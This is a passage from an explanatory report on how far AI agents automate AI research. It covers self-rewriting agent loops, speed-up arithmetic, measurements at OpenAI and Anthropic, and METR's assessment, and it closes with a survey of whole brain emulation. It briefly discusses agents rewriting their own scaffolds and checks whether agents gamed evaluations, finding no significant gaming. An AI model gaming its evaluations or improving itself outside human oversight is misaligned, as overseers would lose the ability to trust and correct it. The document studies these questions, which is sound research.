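The edit seems to have let Qwen use an ability it already had. The share of answers that finished within the limit rose by about 60 percentage points, more than enough to account for the 40-point rise in correct answers. The MIT team also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that seldom repeats itself, and its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Gemma's mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove, according to the Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026).

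In the same study, Astra did create some abilities from scratch by writing the weights of small networks that play simple games. These networks are far simpler than a language model, but people normally produce even networks this small by training them.

Choosing better training data is a more familiar way to improve a model. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models, gave an agent 11,000 chip-hours on H100s to find the best mixture of training data for a model that handles images and text. The agent could not change the model's design, the training code or the evaluator. Its best mixture raised the average score from 58.8% to 62.8%. The company's own researchers had used more than 200,000 chip-hours of experiments and comparisons to find the 58.8% mixture. The agent started from what they had learned, so the chip-hours are not directly comparable, but it did improve on a serious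 effort by specialists. It also found flaws in the benchmarks.

### Becoming better at improving

| Experiment | What the language model or agent changed | Kind of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, on Gemini's training | Code that runs on the chips | A better tool |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffold | A better tool, with some evidence of a better improver |
| AIDE² | The scaffold of a research agent | A better tool for improving other programs |
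| Weight editing at MIT | A small part of another model's weights | A better model |
| Hugging Face's data search | Another model's training data | A better model |

The later agents were probably better at rewriting agents than the first agent was, because the full search kept finding gains for longer than the run in which the first agent made all the changes. Both started with the same agent and the same language model, but only the full search let improved agents do the rewriting.

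Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent with a higher programming score is also better at improving itself, since improving itself is a programming task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that this is often not the case, and proposes judging an agent by the scores of its descendants. Suppose agent A scores 45% and its descendants average 40%, while agent B scores 35% and its descendants average 50%. A loop that selects agents by their own scores would build on A, although B is the better agent to build on.

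A direct test of whether a loop produces better improvers would need several things that ordinary benchmark results lack:

- agents from early, middle and late rounds, all running on the same language model;
- the same job for each of them, such as improving a system that none of them has worked on, with the same budget;
- a score based on how much that system improves, using tasks that the loop never saw;
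- enough repeated runs to rule out luck.

If the late agents produced larger gains than the early ones, they would be better improvers, but that alone wouldn't make the process take off. Suppose the first round adds a gain of g and each later round adds r times the previous round's gain. If r is less than 1, the total approaches g/(1 − r) however long the loop runs. Yampolskiy's compiler gained 20% and then 3%, so r is 0.15, and at that rate the total would level off near 24%. The total can grow without limit only if r stays at 1 or more. Programming benchmarks measure r poorly because no score can pass 100%. The time an agent needs to produce a given improvement would be a better measure.

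### Inventing new methods

All the loops above began with something that worked and changed it piece by piece. Automating AI research as a whole would also require inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concluded that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI evaluation.

Agents have had more success at speeding up the training of small language models, where many adjustments each help a little. In a Prime Intellect contest, agents had to train a small model to a target accuracy in as few steps as possible. They started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. The winning changes included limiting the size of updates and keeping the learning rate high for longer. Kirgis and colleagues list this among the tasks in which agents have beaten human experts.

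Success at this scale may not carry over to the largest models. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, examined 77 records from a similar contest and warned that training a model with 124 million weights is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion. The list of records also leaves out failed attempts by people or agents.

Training contests have the continuity that Ashby described, so a loop can accumulate useful changes one at a time. An entirely new method may bring little benefit until most of it is in place, so someone has to see its promise before the score reflects it.

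### Research questions without a score

Much AI research has no numerical score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on such research using the main questions of two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has drifted away from what the model was built for. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received a question, six days, $3,000 for the language model, further money for computing, and access to the web. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

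The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired computing environments that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. People gave only logistical help with the technical setup, such as patching a bug in the scaffold. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite.

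The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own first ideas. But the agents gave up on these after small experiments with artificial or hand-picked data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours, concluded that no solution of that kind existed, and wrote a paper about the failure. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

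Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold. This agent used its whole budget in just over two days, but otherwise failed in much the same ways. The researchers found no significant gaming in any of these runs, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the data contradicted those claims.

The evidence is thin because it rests on two papers whose graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Two of the study's leaders also acknowledge, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement is near. GPT-6 Astra and other newer models might do better. But the graders mainly complained about the choice of data and experiments, and their comments are specific enough for other experts to check.

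Anonymous peer review would avoid some of these biases and introduce others. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of being accepted, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

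### Why the score matters so much

In a failed side experiment, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the logs from their first trials, which had gone badly, and asked it to improve the scaffold. It gave too much weight to a single example and changed rules throughout the scaffold without fixing the main problems. In AIDE², an agent did a similar job but used benchmarks to decide which changes to keep. Claude Fable 5 had no such test. That may not fully explain the failure, since this was one attempt by a model whose abilities in frontier AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited, but the result is consistent with the others.

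The importance of this gap depends on how much of AI development consists of scored problems. AI as Normal Technology expects fast progress on such problems, including making existing systems more efficient, but doubts that it will lead to broad self-improvement. Kirgis and colleagues concede that AI research might be automated without systems that can answer questions like the two they chose. Developers may be able to turn many open questions into scored ones, as Prime Intellect did by asking for fewer training steps instead of a better theory of training. Devising such a score for general ability would be much harder.

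If an AI reviewer could reliably recognise good research, developers could use its verdicts as a score to train models. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had AI reviewers, including a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers were bad, so only a test that includes some good papers could show whether this reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

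## What partial automation of AI research yields

AI agents now do some AI research, mostly tasks whose results can be clearly scored, and people do the rest. How much this speeds up research depends heavily on the work people still do.

### The speed-up formula

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI now does half of the work ten times as fast. That half shrinks from 50 days to 5, but the other half still takes 50. The project takes 55 days, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast, not ten times. In general, if a share f of the work (measured by the time it used to take) goes s times as fast, the whole speeds up by

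1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it can run on many processors at once. With f = 0.9 and s = 10, the speedup is 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
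| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If an AI does a fraction f of the research, it cannot speed up the whole by more than a factor of 1/(1 − f), however fast it gets. This limits narrow systems in particular. Better engineering can make a narrow system extremely fast at its own part, but if that part is half of the research, the research as a whole can never go more than twice as fast.

The work that people still do also takes up a larger share of the schedule. If AI does 90% of a 100-day project ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, and the 10% left to people takes 10 of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts the same for the company's own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking a growing share of researchers' effort and becoming the main bottlenecks.

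### What the formula leaves out

Much of AI research is waiting for computers. A training run that takes a week on the available chips will take a week whether a person or an AI wrote the code. If waiting takes up 30% of a project and AI does everything else instantly, the project goes only 3.3 times as fast. The formula can count this waiting as part of the work that AI does not speed up, but only if someone knows how much waiting there is. The waiting may also grow when agents start more experiments than the chips can run.

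People also change what they do when a task takes less time. A researcher who can get a chart in one minute instead of thirty may ask for twenty charts, most of which would not have been worth thirty minutes each. In its survey of AI use, METR (2026) therefore separated speed, the difference in how long tasks take, from value, what a team or its leaders would find valuable. METR expects measures of speed to overstate the gain in value because of these extra tasks, although these measures can also miss valuable work that was impossible before.

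How much faster coding speeds up research depends on how far code can replace other work. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, fed this figure into several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Suppose that coding used to be half of the job. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, as a reader of Kwa pointed out on LessWrong. An eightfold rise therefore means either that extra code can partly replace other work or that much of the extra code is worth less than the old code was. Under a common intermediate assumption, research output grows with the square root of code output when coding is half the job, so it would have risen by a factor of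 √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa assumed that a line of code is still as good as it was before 2025. There is reason to doubt this, because METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. Some METR colleagues disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

The formula also counts finished work without accounting for the quality of the ideas behind it. A laboratory that tests ten times as many ideas gets ten times as many improvements only if the extra ideas are as good as the ones it would have tested anyway. Researchers usually test their most promising ideas first, so the extra ones are probably worse. But a single better idea can be worth more than a lot of faster coding, and if AI supplies one, the formula would understate its contribution.

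### When faster research speeds itself up

Whether recursive self-improvement accelerates depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

The simplest case is one in which AI does all of the research and its developers never add another chip. Progress then has to come from software efficiency, the amount of AI work that each chip can do. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. (This is not the r of the earlier compiler example, which compared the gains of successive rounds.)

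After each doubling of efficiency, the research workforce is twice as large, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. It therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three go as follows:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 | 96 |
| 0.8 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
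| 1.2 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. With r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That cannot happen, so r would have to fall at some point, for example as software approached the limit of what a chip can do.

Nobody knows r precisely. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought estimated in 2025 that it would be about 1.2 when AI takes over the research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of this range, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the one before, and the loop soon peters out. At the top, each takes about 60% as long. Earlier work at Epoch AI had found values below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision. Research effort is harder to measure than improvement in an algorithm,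 since the number of people or experiments is only a crude guide to effort.

The condition also assumes full automation. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can never go more than ten times as fast, even with r = 2. An AI that does only part of the research can therefore start the loop, but progress will eventually stop accelerating unless the AI becomes broad enough to take over the rest.

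### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that such growth is unlikely to continue for long, largely because good ideas become harder to find. His main evidence is a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research is like this, a system that improves itself will need more and more effort for each gain. Thorstad adds that one step that is hard to speed up can slow the whole process, and that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the underlying hardware and software.

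Progress does not necessarily slow when returns diminish, because r already accounts for diminishing returns. Transistor counts on chips doubled about every two years for four decades, or some 20 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings. That gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1, even though each doubling took more effort than the last. Anyone who claims that self-improving AI would slow down has to argue that returns diminish faster in AI software than they did in chips. They may well, as several of the estimates of r for software are close to 1 or below it.

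Thorstad's point about intelligence is harder to answer with r, because doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many copies of a model but doesn't make the model twice as capable. If the hardest problems need better ideas rather than more workers, a large increase in efficiency could improve what the AI can design only modestly.

His target, however, is an explosive rise to far beyond human level. A narrow or sub-human system could help produce a general AI without any explosion, since general AI only has to match people. With r at 0.8, progress would slow after full automation but still continue.

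### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

The simple model has a large gap because it ignores that AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. Suppose research output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so that doubling the labour alone multiplies output by √2. Then r is halved, so an r of 1.2 becomes 0.6 and progress slows down instead of speeding up. If research needs experiments and labour in fixed proportions, extra AI researchers eventually add nothing.

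People who doubt that computing power will limit progress so tightly reply that AI researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, find bugs before a run starts, and learn more from small models. More efficient training methods also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Others argue that some improvements show up only at full scale, so even a very clever researcher would need a full-scale run to find them.

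Data from AI companies have not settled whether labour can replace computing power in AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their first model, labour and computing power could easily replace each other. When they accounted for the growing size of leading AI models, and so of the experiments needed to improve them, they got the opposite result, that each was of little use without the other.

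OpenAI asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. So researchers seem to think that losing 30% of their chips would hurt about as much as losing 40% of their colleagues. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, but they suggest that neither staff nor computing power is close to worthless without more of the other.

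In the summer of 2026, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run a powerful new model, Astra. In the following week, the chips allocated to certain experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%. According to OpenAI, work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Such quick reuse is what one would expect if researchers have more experiments in mind than they can run.

### Success rates at OpenAI

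In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report under the same title, estimated how often agents complete the research tasks staff give them without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The rates differ greatly by type of work. Agents did best at monitoring training runs and worst at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

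These percentages are not speed-ups, but a simple calculation connects the two. Take a three-hour task, and suppose that handing it to an agent and checking the result takes a person half an hour. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task. With a success rate of 46%, the person spends 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours on average, so s is only about 1.4. The same assumptions give these results for particular kinds of work:

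| Type of work | Agents' success rate | Speed-up on a three-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 2.7 |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 2.2 |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 1.2 |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | 1.1 |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% | 1.1 |

Delegating the task would waste the person's time if the success rate were below about 17%. Real failures often waste less time than this implies, because a half-finished attempt can still help and people can correct an agent on the way. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. But failures can also do more harm, since a task that looks finished may contain mistakes that nobody notices until later.

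The rise in the success rate since March may partly reflect what researchers choose to delegate, a warning OpenAI itself gives, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers learn which jobs agents handle well and stop delegating the others, the rate rises even if the agents don't improve. The rate understates progress if researchers delegate harder tasks as the agents improve. It also excludes tasks that nobody delegates, and in September high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents wrote.

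OpenAI's interviews about where ideas came from are more informative about machines designing their successors. Some of the researchers interviewed worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas. These are the recollections of a few people, and it is hard to tell who had an idea that came out of a long conversation. Even so, they show an AI making a small contribution to the design of a stronger AI, with people in charge.

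### Code and research at Anthropic

Anthropic published a more direct estimate in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended this trend and concluded that near-full automation by the end of 2027 was plausible.

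The 26% may differ from f in the speed-up formula for two reasons. Claude models produced the ratings behind it, and their ratings of who led a project may differ from those of the people involved. The total amount of work can also grow. For example, if people lead 100 projects and agents become cheap enough for Claude to lead 35 small ones that nobody would have bothered with before, Claude would lead 26% of the projects, although people would still lead all of the original 100. Weighting projects by importance would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to decide how important each project was.

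Extending the trend is even riskier, because the first quarter of the work to be automated is probably the easiest. The remaining projects are more likely to depend on judgement, where agents have improved more slowly than in coding.

Anthropic has also tested one kind of research judgement by comparing the next step Claude proposed at difficult points in real research sessions with the one a human researcher took. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is useful to measure because much of research is a series of such choices, but a single bad choice can make a project fail. If a project had ten difficult choices and each went well 64% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would go well about 1% of the time. People make bad choices too, but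 they usually notice and recover, which a test of single steps cannot capture.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff studied internal data on training, staffing and unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

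The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the confidence interval. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

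OpenAI's figures also point to a smaller change. iXBT reports that OpenAI measured its progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on an internal version of the index. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 1.2 times the field's, although the two figures cover different models and partly overlapping periods.

A faster rise in scores can have several causes. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training computation faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One may be the spread of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, all three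 concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, so developers can use them heavily in training, and the gains may be smaller in other fields.

The speed-up formula shows how much automation METR's figures would require. If AI caused 80% of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, other factors alone would have raised the pace to about 1.18, and AI would have multiplied that by a further 1.6. AI could do that by making about 42% of the work ten times as fast. Partial automation is therefore enough to explain the result, without an AI that designs models by itself.

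Staff told METR that AI mainly sped up research by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no highly significant autonomous contribution yet to the most important stages of training. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised this finding similarly and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

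Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal polls, those using its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's. But this figure and the lower figure can both be roughly right, because if AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes 1.85 times as fast.

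A productivity multiplier can also mean something much stronger. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research about an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, describes one stronger reading, in which AI would have to be as useful to the company as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post calls such a gain very unlikely and says that if it were real, powerful AI would be much closer than its author had believed.

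Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up would have exposed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster. METR's staff did not fully agree among themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to publish its overall conclusions and disclose that material was missing. This makes a deliberately flattering result unlikely, but it does not help anyone find honest mistakes.

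The redactions matter most for the forecast of further progress. METR saw no sign that a shortage of chips, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress over the following 12 months, which counts against the view that computing power is already a tight limit. However, METR changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as more data came in, and said it was not confident in the conclusion. A year of faster progress also can't be used to determine r, because Anthropic's people, chips and methods were all changing at once, while r describes what would happen with the research fully automated and the chips fixed.

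In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### Long tasks and good judgement

METR also tests publicly available models on tasks that resemble parts of AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its November update, mainly uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.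 On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

A model with a time horizon of 27 hours fails half of its attempts at 27-hour tasks, and those tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer. In real research, finding out what to do can take longer than doing it, so such a model can't necessarily replace a researcher for 27 hours. The trend is strong evidence that AI will soon handle much larger pieces of well-specified work, which raises both f and s, but it is weaker evidence about the share of research that nobody has specified.

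The same update included tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness may not last, because METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

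The failure to design useful evaluations matters most for a system meant to design a general AI, because such a system depends on a good evaluator. OpenAI's agents had similar trouble building environments for training and evaluation.

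## How whole brain emulation would work and how far it has got

Copying a brain would avoid the problem of recognising general intelligence in an unfamiliar design, because the original already has it. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a software model, and running the model. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed the field 17 years later and used slightly different steps:

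1. Record the activity of the brain's neurons while the animal is alive.
2. Map the brain's structure after the animal's death, above all which neurons connect to which.
3. Build a model from both kinds of data, run it, and test it against the real animal.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. How far they have got depends heavily on the size of the brain:

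| Species | Neurons | Most activity recorded at once | Wiring mapped | Largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About half the neurons | Complete, in about ten animals | Whole nervous system, with basic movements in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | Roughly 100,000 | About 80% of the brain | Whole brain scanned, checking unfinished | Mostly single circuits |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Tens of thousands | Complete, male and female | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
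| Mouse | 70 million | About a million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Whole cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny samples in patients | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between simulating a brain's outputs and emulating their internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none.

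Better training would not fix this, because many different brains could have written the same diary. A lifelong diary of ten million words takes up about 60 megabytes. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that even a simple model of a human brain would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, roughly 17 to 50 million times the size of the diary.

Schons, a physician who led the work on the 2025 report, argues that an emulation must include at least four things: the wiring, the activity of the neurons, how experience changes the wiring (plasticity), and some influences from outside the neurons, such as hormones. No existing model has all four. Nobody knows how much more detail a faithful model would need. If it had to track individual molecules, the estimates of cost and computing power in current plans would be far too low.

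### Recording activity

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. Modellers use recordings of spikes to work out how each neuron responds to its inputs, and later to check whether the model's neurons behave like the real ones.

Electrodes time spikes precisely, but they reach only hundreds to a few thousand neurons and damage the tissue they pass through. The main alternative is calcium imaging, in which researchers genetically modify neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. Researchers have filmed about a million neurons in the mouse cortex this way, but often at only 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to separate the individual spikes of many neurons. A newer method, voltage imaging, can follow tens of thousands of neurons in a zebrafish larva at nearly the speed of their spikes, though only for short periods.

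No method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Even in the worm, which has only 302 neurons, the best recordings cover about half of them when researchers hold the animal still and less than a third when it crawls freely. Crawling worms are harder to record because the head swings by nearly twice its own width every second and the body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow.

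Critics of brain emulation often point out that no one has produced a working emulation of a worm. Schons replies that a small animal can be harder to record than a larger one. That explains why the data are missing, but the worm is still a reason for caution, because biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986 and have not yet produced an emulation.

Recording all the activity in a larger brain would take far more measurements than anyone can make. If each neuron requires 200 measurements a second, a mouse brain requires 14 billion a second and a human brain 17.2 trillion. Filming a million neurons 20 times a second yields 20 million measurements a second, so the mouse brain requires 700 times as many and the human brain 860,000 times as many. Microscopes also cannot image deep into living tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain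 extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

They propose to work around this by learning how structure determines activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then predicting the activity of larger brains mostly from their structure. Emulating a human brain probably depends on this approach, which Schons calls speculative and surprisingly little explored.

Watching neurons also doesn't always reveal which ones drive others, however many a microscope can see. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both. An experimenter can find out by switching A off with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues want such tests across whole nervous systems, starting with small ones. They also want sensors for the hundreds of chemical signals that alter how neurons respond,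 since present sensors detect only a small fraction of them.

### Mapping the wiring

Researchers can spend years scanning a dead brain because it stays still. They preserve it, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, such as splitting one neuron in two or merging two into one. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.

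The largest connectome so far, by number of neurons, is that of a male fruit fly, published in September 2026. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, say it took a decade to produce and has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which the 2024 map of a female brain left out. That June, another team published a fly connectome that adds connections to the rest of the body. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*, Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who helped lead that work, compares the earlier maps to "a brain in a vat".

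These maps show wiring but not activity, and modellers most need both kinds of data from the same animal. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva during behavioural tasks and then scanned its brain. By September 2026, Google's team had released a preliminary dataset combining activity and structure from one larva, but people had not finished checking the map.

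The best matched data on activity and wiring in the mouse brain come from a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director* reports that scientists recorded 76,000 cells while the mouse watched video clips, then mapped 523 million connections in the tissue. Extending this to a whole mouse brain is hard partly because mouse neurons are large. Checking one can take a person 40 hours or more, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. In October 2026, SciTechDaily's *Researchers Map the Brain's Mysterious "Blue Place" and Discover a Record-Breaking Neuron* reported that scientists had traced a mouse neuron for 70 centimetres, several times the length of the animal.

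A complete connectome would still leave out much of what a model needs. It would give the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the synapses' exact strength or delay, or the neurons' electrical properties (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Expansion microscopy may supply some of this. Researchers infuse the tissue with a polymer that expands it up to twentyfold, so that the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can then use coloured labels to mark molecules that electron microscopes mostly miss.

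### What a map costs

The first worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. At various prices, a map of a whole mouse or human brain would cost:

| Price per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
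| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

The price of mapping a neuron fell 165-fold in about four decades, to $100. It would have to fall another 10,000-fold before mapping a human brain cost $860 million. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030. However, the $100 figure comes from animals with small neurons, and Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for each rodent neuron.

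Estimates of the time and money needed to map a mouse brain have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that it would take up to 17 years, with $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Schons now sees a path to a complete map in about five years for $100 million. He credits expansion microscopy and two ways of reducing the proofreading. Google's tracing software PATHFINDER cuts proofreading about 80-fold. The research organisation E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which shows up as a distinct colour and helps software match pieces of the same neuron.

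Cutting Wellcome's proofreading estimate 80-fold brings it down to $90–260 million, which could use up the whole $100 million before any imaging is paid for. The $100 million figure therefore also requires the coloured labels to remove much of the remaining proofreading, and imaging to become far cheaper. No team has yet mapped a whole mouse brain with these methods, and elsewhere in the same essay Schons puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions. A US National Institutes of Health project aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Five years looks optimistic, but even at $300 million the map would cost far less than Wellcome expected.

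### Running a model

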